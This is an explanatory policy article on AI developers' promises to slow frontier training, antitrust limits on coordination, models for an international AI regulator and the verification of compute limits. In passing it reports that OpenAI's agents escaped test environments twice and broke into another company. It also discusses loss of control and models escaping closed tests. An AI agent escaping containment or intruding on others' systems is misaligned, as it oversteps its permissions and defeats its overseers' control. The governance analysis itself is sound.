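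| OpenAI: no training until safeguards improve | No | Open | Very little, since OpenAI judges the safeguards |
| Anthropic: later pretraining | No | January at the earliest | Little without access to its computers or staff |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | No | 14 days for each new frontier model; an experiment | Little without access to its research records |
| Anthropic: no general release until classifiers improve | No | Open | Whether it releases a model, but not whether the classifiers are good enough |
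| Anthropic: common limits on pace | Yes, on rivals and governments | Open | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI: limits on superintelligence | Yes, on a shared agreement | Open | Published test scores, if companies agree on a measure |

The unilateral promises are more specific than the joint ones, but nearly all of them still require trust, because the public cannot watch a company train a model. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably reveal a lie about something so public.

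Evaluators embedded in an AI company could compare its earlier training schedule with its present one and report whether it had slowed down. Of all the promises, the one to admit these evaluators does the most to make the others believable.

### How far have the companies slowed in practice?

AI developers' public releases do not show them slowing down. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. The day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, Google DeepMind said the process had helped produce Gemini's recent gains, Constantin reported. Hassabis had endorsed pacing 11 weeks earlier.

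Releases are an imperfect measure of whether developers are slowing down, because a company might have trained a model months before releasing it. Some releases also make AI cheaper without making it more capable. But releases are most of what customers and rivals see, and frequent releases encourage rivals to hurry.

Anthropic's original safety policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The November delay resembles what the old policy might have required, but such delays are now at Anthropic's discretion. Berkowitz observed that the company had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile.

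AI developers have financial reasons not to slow down. In its November securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. A company with such commitments needs revenue to grow quickly, and new models are its main way of attracting customers. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

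Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on 30 November, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that shareholders did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss. OpenAI made a larger financial concession by postponing its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. While it remains private, OpenAI does not have to explain a pause to public shareholders every quarter.

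### Is the talk of slowing down just marketing?

On 18 November signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change to Anthropic's policy. According to The Next Web, the signatories included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

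Amodei argues that a safety-minded company at the front can induce others to copy its good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledges that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic thereby draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate.

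Other critics doubt the motives behind the call for a slowdown. Trent argued that Anthropic used fear of extinction as marketing and that "pacing" would protect its position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, thought the call was designed to fail.

Karpf, a frequent critic of technology executives, was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was sincere. He objected that a company's moral concerns and financial interests conflict, so society should not rely on the company to restrain itself. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can punish a bank that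 ignores them. Anthropic could ignore an evaluator and lose only some of its reputation.

Marketing explains the essays better than it explains some of the companies' actions. OpenAI gained little good publicity from admitting that its agents had escaped again. Some of Amodei's legal proposals would also cost Anthropic money. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted light regulation would ask for the opposite on both points.

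Karpf's argument is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Landymore (2026) made a similar point in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* by sarcastically wishing that someone could do something about it. Altman and Amodei control two of the companies setting the pace. They can correctly reply that their companies are not the whole industry, but that does not explain why each delay has lasted only weeks or months.

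Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post tried to explain this with numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks a fast race has an 80% chance of ending well if it takes part, but only a 60% chance if it drops out. Stopping alone would then make disaster more likely, even if Anthropic considered a 20% risk appalling and wanted everyone to stop. The reasoning is sound if those guesses are right, but every developer has a motive to believe it is the responsible one. If they all reason this way, they all continue, including those whose presence makes the race more dangerous.

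### Would a slowdown be dangerous or needless?

Trump still mainly objects that a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead over China. Two days before Amodei's essay, Huang had disagreed with calls to slow down. He also advised governments to wait for actual harm, which makes a slowdown seem unnecessary.

Amodei thinks the United States has room to be careful. In an essay quoted by ABC News, he wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, so that Chinese developers cannot use the time to catch up. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If a six-week delay set progress back by six full weeks, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and several such delays would reduce it substantially.

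Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States cannot solve the problem before its lead runs out, however carefully it uses the time. He wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible and the government to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

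*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing to people who want AI to advance quickly, with the slogan that slow AI is smooth AI and smooth AI is fast AI. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since the escapes of July and September both interrupted its training. A company that secured its test environments first might lose less time overall. The argument is stronger for accidents that stop work than for dangers that a company could ignore for years without loss.

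### Does antitrust law allow rivals to slow down together?

AI developers probably could not legally slow down just by agreeing with one another. Amodei asked the US government to consider waivers from antitrust law, which protects competition, so that developers could coordinate. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption to start addressing safety, ABC News reported. Both can be right, because the law treats a joint limit on development very differently from most other safety measures.

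Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to release no more than one frontier model a year, their promises would look much like a limit on output. The government can bring criminal charges in such cases, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

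An agreement to slow research is less familiar, so a court might weigh its effects on competition before deciding. Safety would still be a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

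In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against the main American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. They had allegedly held back technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back something dangerous. But both would be agreements between rivals not to compete in innovation, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

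Developers can take several steps without an antitrust exemption. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. They can usually share information about hazards and write technical safety standards together, provided they don't use this work to fix prices or exclude competitors. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, so that they would not need an agreement among themselves.

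Congress could also permit an agreement under government supervision. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The law exists mainly to help the country produce what it needs, so it is unclear whether it would protect an agreement to develop AI more slowly. A new exemption would be safer for the companies, but it would need the support of Congress and probably of a president who has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

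## Would a new international AI regulator work?

A new international body could probably set common safety tests for frontier AI and check whether national authorities apply them. It could not stop a developer in the United States or China unless that country's government agreed. International organisations rarely have the power to enforce their own rules, so they rely on their members, which can close an airspace, refuse a shipment or cut off a bank. An AI regulator's power would therefore depend on which countries joined and what they could withhold from the others.

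### What would a regulator do?

"Regulator" covers several functions that different bodies could perform. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight, from safety research to control of inputs such as chips, and found that existing international bodies performed only a few. The table shows who performs the six most relevant functions for frontier AI in late 2026.

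| Function | Who performs it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | The UN's scientific panel; the *International AI Safety Report* | Access to evidence that companies keep private |
| Setting standards | ISO and IEC, the OECD, national bodies such as CAISI | Agreed limits on severe risk |
| Certifying | Private auditors, against general management standards | An accepted certificate that a frontier model is safe |
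| Inspecting | The European Commission by law; British and American institutes by agreement | An international inspector |
| Responding to incidents | National authorities; a planned US–China channel | A duty to warn every affected country |
| Sanctioning | The European Commission and national governments | An international penalty |

Testing is further along than enforcement. The British institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that experts have no agreed method for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Any certifier, national or international, would need such a method for its certificates to mean much.

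### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and Guterres soon supported the idea. Within a year, the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Altman cited the nuclear agency again in July 2026.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign safeguards agreements with the agency. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

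Each government declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, the missing 8 kg is the amount the agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone moved material between visits. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

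The nuclear safeguards system grew slowly. Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the model agreement for today's inspections dates from the early 1970s.

The agency has also failed in two ways. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who were checking its declared material, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since used more intelligence from governments and sought wider access. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the country's declared figures in 1992. The country expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the problem, but its members could not agree on a response that worked.

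Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that although a trained model may be a file, training one takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the main nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

The comparison with nuclear material fails once training ends. Stolen plutonium is missing from the plant, but someone can copy a model and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The amount of computing that inspectors would need to look for also keeps shrinking. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years.

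The political difference is larger. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that the nuclear treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. For AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China, both recognised nuclear powers that never had to accept such inspections.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

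ICAO audits governments, not airlines. Its auditors examine whether a country has adequate aviation laws, licenses its crews properly and deals with safety problems, and ICAO publishes the results. The results matter because other members can close their airspace to that country's airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator falls short. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. So a small country that wants its airlines to fly abroad has a strong reason to pass its audit, and it can get help to do so. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there until the country had resolved them.

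The weak point is the regulator whose approvals other countries rely on. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on that approval. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did.

AI developers want foreign customers as much as airlines do, and a government can block a paid AI service much as it can turn away an airline. But while planes have to land where officials can stop them, a developer needs no foreign permission to use a model only in its own laboratory, and anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a ban.

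### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB would be the easiest model for the G20 to copy, because the G20 created it in 2009 without a treaty. Carney, who later chaired the FSB, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI, according to the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

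Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, including the United States and China, agree on standards by consensus at the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Members have no legal duty to follow the standards, but they commit to peer review. Officials from other members examine how well a country has put a standard into effect, and the FSB publishes the findings. Since 2011 the FSB has also named the banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and national supervisors require those banks to hold extra capital.

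Large banks are much better capitalised than they were in 2008. But peer review did not stop the United States from loosening its rules for medium-sized banks in 2018 and 2019, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023. When Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list, ran into trouble the same month, the Swiss government arranged for a rival to take it over instead of using the plan officials had prepared for winding it up.

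Frontier AI resembles banking in that a few large companies create most of the danger and one company's failure can harm many others. An AI board could name the frontier developers and ask governments to put stricter duties on them. But the members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) already had supervisors with legal power over banks, and they shared a measure of safety, the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk. The United States has no such supervisor for frontier AI, and there is no comparable measure of AI safety.

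### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Since 1988 the IPCC has brought scientists together to review published research, but it makes no rules. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, and scientists can reject changes that conflict with the underlying research. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers.

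The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later. Global carbon dioxide emissions have nevertheless risen by more than half since then. Governments that agree about a danger may still disagree about who should pay to reduce it.

The UN's scientific panel on AI already does a job similar to the IPCC's. It produced its preliminary report in three months, while a full IPCC cycle takes six to eight years. The comparison is weakest on access to evidence, because climate scientists work mostly with public data, while AI companies hold much of the best information about frontier models. A panel that cannot require companies to share this information will sometimes learn about a danger only when a company announces it publicly.

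### The case for an international body

National regulators protect people inside their own borders, but AI can harm people in countries other than the one where it was built. Someone could use a model trained in one country to design a pathogen in a second and release it in a third. The third country's regulator might have had no authority over the developer.

Competition gives governments a reason to be less careful than they would all like to be. Suppose two countries each decide whether to require a long safety test. To use invented numbers, skipping the test gains a country 3 points in faster growth but adds expected harm worth 2 points to each country. Each country does better by skipping, whatever the other does, because it gains 3 points and bears only 2 of the 4 points of harm it causes. But if both skip the test, each gains 3 and suffers 4, so both end up worse off than if both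 had tested. An agreement could solve this problem if each country could see that the other was keeping it. A government that thinks the harm is close to zero, however, will not see a problem to solve.

Developers can also escape national rules by training or selling from a more lenient country. Ho and colleagues argue that national regulation may not control the risks even in the country that adopts it, because people can use AI services across borders. This argument is stronger for copied models than for frontier training, because a copied model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. A frontier data centre takes years to build and needs as much electricity as a city, so its owner can't easily move it to avoid a law.

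Companies have their own reasons to want common rules. They would rather run one set of tests than a dozen, and they don't want careless rivals to undercut them. Trager and colleagues add that an accident at one company can turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

### The objections

Ho and colleagues accept that international standard-setting tends to be slow, so a treaty that listed particular tests could be obsolete before it took effect. But governments can write treaties that are easier to update. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty could similarly let experts revise tests and thresholds.

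Disasters also speed up negotiations. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. A strong AI regulator is therefore more likely after a catastrophe than before one, when it would do the most good.

Two papers give reasons to doubt that rivals can agree on AI regulation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the language of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, and concludes that the three are governing different things. In American policy, for example, "safety" mostly means that a system is technically robust. Official vocabulary is only indirect evidence, though, because governments that describe AI differently could still agree to test whether a model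 helps people make nerve gas. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that overlapping institutions can govern commercial AI, but that the obstacles to governing the strategic pursuit of human-level AI are structural and can't be removed by designing institutions better.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safeguards while building up their own arsenals. Both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and the safeguards did not limit their own weapons. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. An agreement to prevent misuse therefore looks more achievable than one that restricts the two countries' leading developers.

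In 2024 Belfield expected independent tests of new models to supply the evidence that governments needed to agree on the risks. More evidence may be necessary for an agreement, but it has not been enough. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, yet Washington still rejects an international regulator.

States could misuse a regulator by sending inspectors to learn a rival's secrets, as some countries are believed to have done through the IAEA. Companies could capture it because they employ most of the experts it would need. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for a finance-style warning system, suggests making officials wait before moving between the regulator and industry, and hiring enough technical staff that the regulator does not depend on the companies. Choosing board members is harder. The IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear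 technology. Doing the same for AI would encourage the United States and China to join, but it would also give the countries with the most to lose from strict rules a large say in writing them.

A body that could decide who trains powerful AI might become dangerously powerful, particularly if one government came to control it. This objection is strongest against proposals for an international project that would build frontier AI, and much weaker against an auditor that owns no models and publishes its findings. Legislators can reduce the danger further by limiting what data the body may collect and by making its powers expire unless they renew them.

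Enforcement is the hardest objection to answer. The IAEA relies on the Security Council for enforcement, and the United States and China have vetoes there. Another option is to enforce safety rules through trade. A 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that agreements on trade and finance did much better. Trager and colleagues cite this finding in favour of tying AI safety to trade. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, since countries may comply with trade agreements mainly because they profit from them, and a safety rule attached to trade might not work as well.

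### Could compatible national regulators be enough?

Some researchers would avoid a central authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours a network in which countries recognise one another's work. It cites Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and water supplies that many overlapping groups managed without a single controller. Under mutual recognition, the British institute could test a model for cyberattacks and the Japanese institute could accept the result.

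Coordination between national regulators would be quicker to start than a treaty organisation. It could also cover most of the danger with only a few regulators, because few countries have frontier developers. If an American and a Chinese agency each had the power to block a dangerous release and used compatible tests, a new international body would add much less.

The United States has no such agency, so other countries' regulators can make their rules compatible with one another's but have no American regulator to coordinate with. Regulators also need someone to check them, as the 737 MAX showed. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which are more reassuring than an inspection by the building's owner.

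A small agency could support national regulators without replacing them. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes one that would maintain shared evidence and support common standards for safety testing, but would not license every model. An article on Völkerrechtsblog goes further and argues for developing China's proposal into a treaty organisation that could harmonise standards and monitor compliance. The smaller agency would be much easier for Washington to accept, though the administration has opposed even the UN's scientific panel.

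### How a body that certifies regulators would work

The most detailed plan for giving such a body some force comes from Trager and colleagues, two of whose 12 authors worked at Microsoft. They propose an International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would work like this:

1. Member governments agree on minimum safety standards for frontier models.
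2. Each government licenses frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
3. The organisation audits the government. It checks the law, the regulator's ability to enforce it and the results.
4. Members refuse AI products from countries that have no certificate, and may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

Suppose a Canadian company plans a large training run. It tells the Canadian regulator what data and computers it will use, and the regulator has someone test the model for dangerous abilities. The organisation's auditors later review a sample of cases and find that the regulator has been approving models without checking whether they can escape from a closed test environment. Canada gets time to correct this. If it does not, it loses its certificate, and other members stop buying Canadian AI services and stop selling chips to Canada.

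The organisation would punish nobody. Each member would act under its own trade law, and could keep its certificate only if that law required it to act. Governments would therefore need a political effort to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas under most treaties they need one to enforce them. An acknowledged drawback is that if an important market left, others might follow, and the enforcement rule could collapse.

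Letting national officials deal with companies also protects secrets, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter an American laboratory. Small countries without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

Parts of the plan are out of date. It suggested licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that amount by Belfield's figures. Under the plan, members would also refuse any goods whose supply chain involved uncertified AI. So many companies now use AI to write code and design products that customs officers could not enforce this. A workable rule would cover direct access to frontier models and perhaps cloud computing. Chip controls would be easier to apply at the border, but checking what customers do with the chips is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technical mechanisms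 many international proposals depend on are not yet ready for use.

### If the United States stays out

Without the United States, members would lose most of their power over chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, so members could not threaten to withhold them. Some members might control other parts of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a Dutch government that cut off American customers would risk its most important alliance, so the threat would not be very credible.

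Members could still close their markets to uncertified American models. If the EU, Canada, Japan and others all did so, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose many customers. The members' own companies would also lose access to the best AI, and the US government might respond with tariffs. Members would probably look for an exception first, such as letting an American developer get its own certificate by submitting its models to a European or Canadian regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI might accept, since both already support mandatory tests.

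Even then, members could do little about models that American companies use only internally. For models that the companies sell, the organisation would mostly do what the EU's AI Act already does, but across a larger market.

A regulator without the United States might still be worth having, because the United States could join later. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and by then the inspection system was well established. But AI is moving too fast for governments to count on having that long.

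### If China stays out

If the United States joined but China did not, the organisation would cover the most capable models and most of the chip supply. American developers could not escape its standards by moving to another member country. The US government would also have a reason to keep the system strict, because certification would help American companies sell abroad.

Members would have less influence over China, which already faces American controls on advanced chips and is developing its own chips. The threat of losing imports would therefore add only some pressure. Members could block Chinese AI services, but not open-weight models already in use. Countries that rely on those models might prefer to stay out of the organisation or join the one China has proposed. The world could end up with two sets of standards, each with its own suppliers.

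The arrangement would also be hard to sustain in Washington. American developers would have to wait for tests while Chinese rivals did not, and each new Chinese model would strengthen the argument for leaving. If the United States left, it could set off the collapse that Trager and colleagues describe. Members could make this less likely by keeping the tests short and limiting them to the most dangerous abilities. They could also invite China to share incident reports and compare test results before asking it to accept audits. If Amodei is right that the American lead is short, they would not have long to bring China in.

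## How could a shared slowdown be verified?

Rivals that agreed to slow down together could check a limit on the largest training runs fairly well, because such runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Checking what a finished model can do, or how a company uses its models internally, would be much harder. Some methods are ready, such as protecting whistleblowers and placing outside evaluators inside companies, but the devices that would let two distrustful governments monitor each other's chips are mostly still designs.

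In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms control for intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reported that, according to Anthropic, this would require a credible way to show that the leading developers had slowed. Under the 1987 treaty on those missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, checking what came out.

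### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. In each pair, the first shows how good the outcome is for A and the second how good it is for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two countries that skipped safety tests, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Trust does not solve this problem, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own.

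Verification can change the result. Suppose B has a probability p of catching A in time to start racing again. A then gets 1 if B catches it and 4 if B does not, so cheating is worth on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Slowing is worth 3, so it is a better choice than cheating when p, the chance that the checks detect cheating, is more than one third. Cheating can therefore be the worse choice even if the checks miss more than half of it.

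*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed version for two countries that includes the risk of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring. In the paper's main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A government that thought one violation could be catastrophic would therefore want a much higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires.

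False alarms also raise the requirement. If B wrongly accuses an honest A 10% of the time and goes back to racing, slowing is worth only 2.8 to A, and p has to be above 40%. A monitoring system that raises the alarm too easily can therefore cause the agreement to collapse.

Cheating also has to be detected early enough for the other country to respond. Gan models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of a joint pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries would have kept installing chips. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need. In the example, monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to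 almost 32 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts, but the results suggest that a long pause should limit new chips as well as training.

The problem is easier if racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of its own system. A then has no reason to race if B slows, because slowing together is worth 3. A would still race if it expected B to race, because racing would be worth 1 and slowing 0. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Slowing is therefore better when q is above one half, and public commitments or early steps that both sides can see might give A that much assurance without inspectors.

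Which version fits depends on what the parties believe. Trump values the American lead so highly that he probably rates racing alone at close to 4. Better evidence about loss of control could lower that number, so research on the danger could reduce how much verification an agreement needs.

### What could an agreement limit?

| Limit | What outsiders can observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
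| Release of new models | Almost everything, since customers can see a launch | It does not restrict models that a company keeps to itself |
| Training compute | Chips, buildings and electricity | Developers need less compute each year for the same result |
| Capability | Test scores, if the developer hands over the model | Tests can miss what a model is able to do |
| Internal use of models for AI research | Very little without access to records and staff | The same work can serve safety and capability |

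A limit on releases is the easiest to check but does the least to address recursive self-improvement. A limit on developers' internal use of their models would address that danger directly, but it is the hardest to observe, so most treaty proposals start with compute.

### How visible is a large training run?

Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in training. With 100,000 of them, the run would take:

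10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Newer chips are faster, so a developer could use fewer of them or finish sooner, but it would still need a very large installation for months.

Such an installation is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which requires cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed the smaller ones. The operator also needs building permits, a large electricity supply and staff.

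Investigators could trace AI chips before they are installed, because few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. If one owner had them all, they would be enough for ten installations of 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think even one installation of that size would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule it out.

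Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can do compute accounting, comparing what the chips could have done with what the owner says they did. This works much better for enforcing a high limit on training compute than a low one. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s can deliver about 10²⁶ useful FLOP. If the owner's records of training and customer use add up to 9 × 10²⁵, about 10²⁵ is unaccounted for. Idle time or repairs may explain some of the gap. But 10²⁵ FLOP is also the level of training compute at which the EU's AI Act normally treats a model as a systemic risk, so inspectors who accepted a 10% margin of error in a data centre this size could overlook such a model every month.

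### How quickly would a fixed limit become outdated?

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. This is a separate trend from the falling price of running a finished model, which is faster. If the training trend continued, the 10²⁷ FLOP run would shrink like this:

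| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,700 |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore allow much more capable models after three years than it does today. Soon after the second year, the run would also fit into a data centre of fewer than 10,000 H100s, a size that satellites detect much less reliably. This could happen sooner, because AI now does part of the research that makes training more efficient. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

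Governments could lower the limit every year, but then they would have to watch more companies and smaller data centres. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, shows how intrusive a low limit would be. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each used four to five times as much compute as the ban would allow. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 100 H100 chips for 290 days, too few to detect by satellite. The draft therefore requires any group of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher.

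The draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would steadily weaken the compute limits. Restrictions on research are harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier still need big computers to find out which to keep. There are also few of these researchers, probably tens of thousands at most, which makes policing easier, though this will help less as AI takes over their work.

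### How would the checks work?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer trained its models as it declared, that those models comply with the rules, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A system that neglects any one of these tasks is weak, because a violator will look for the gap.

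This table sets out the main methods. The last column shows what a company or government would have to reveal.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and location checks | Who owns the chips and where they are | Few manufacturers to track, but no international registry | Modest: reveals computing capacity, not models |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether chips are doing what the owner declared | Visits could start soon; secure monitoring devices need development | High, unless devices limit what inspectors see |
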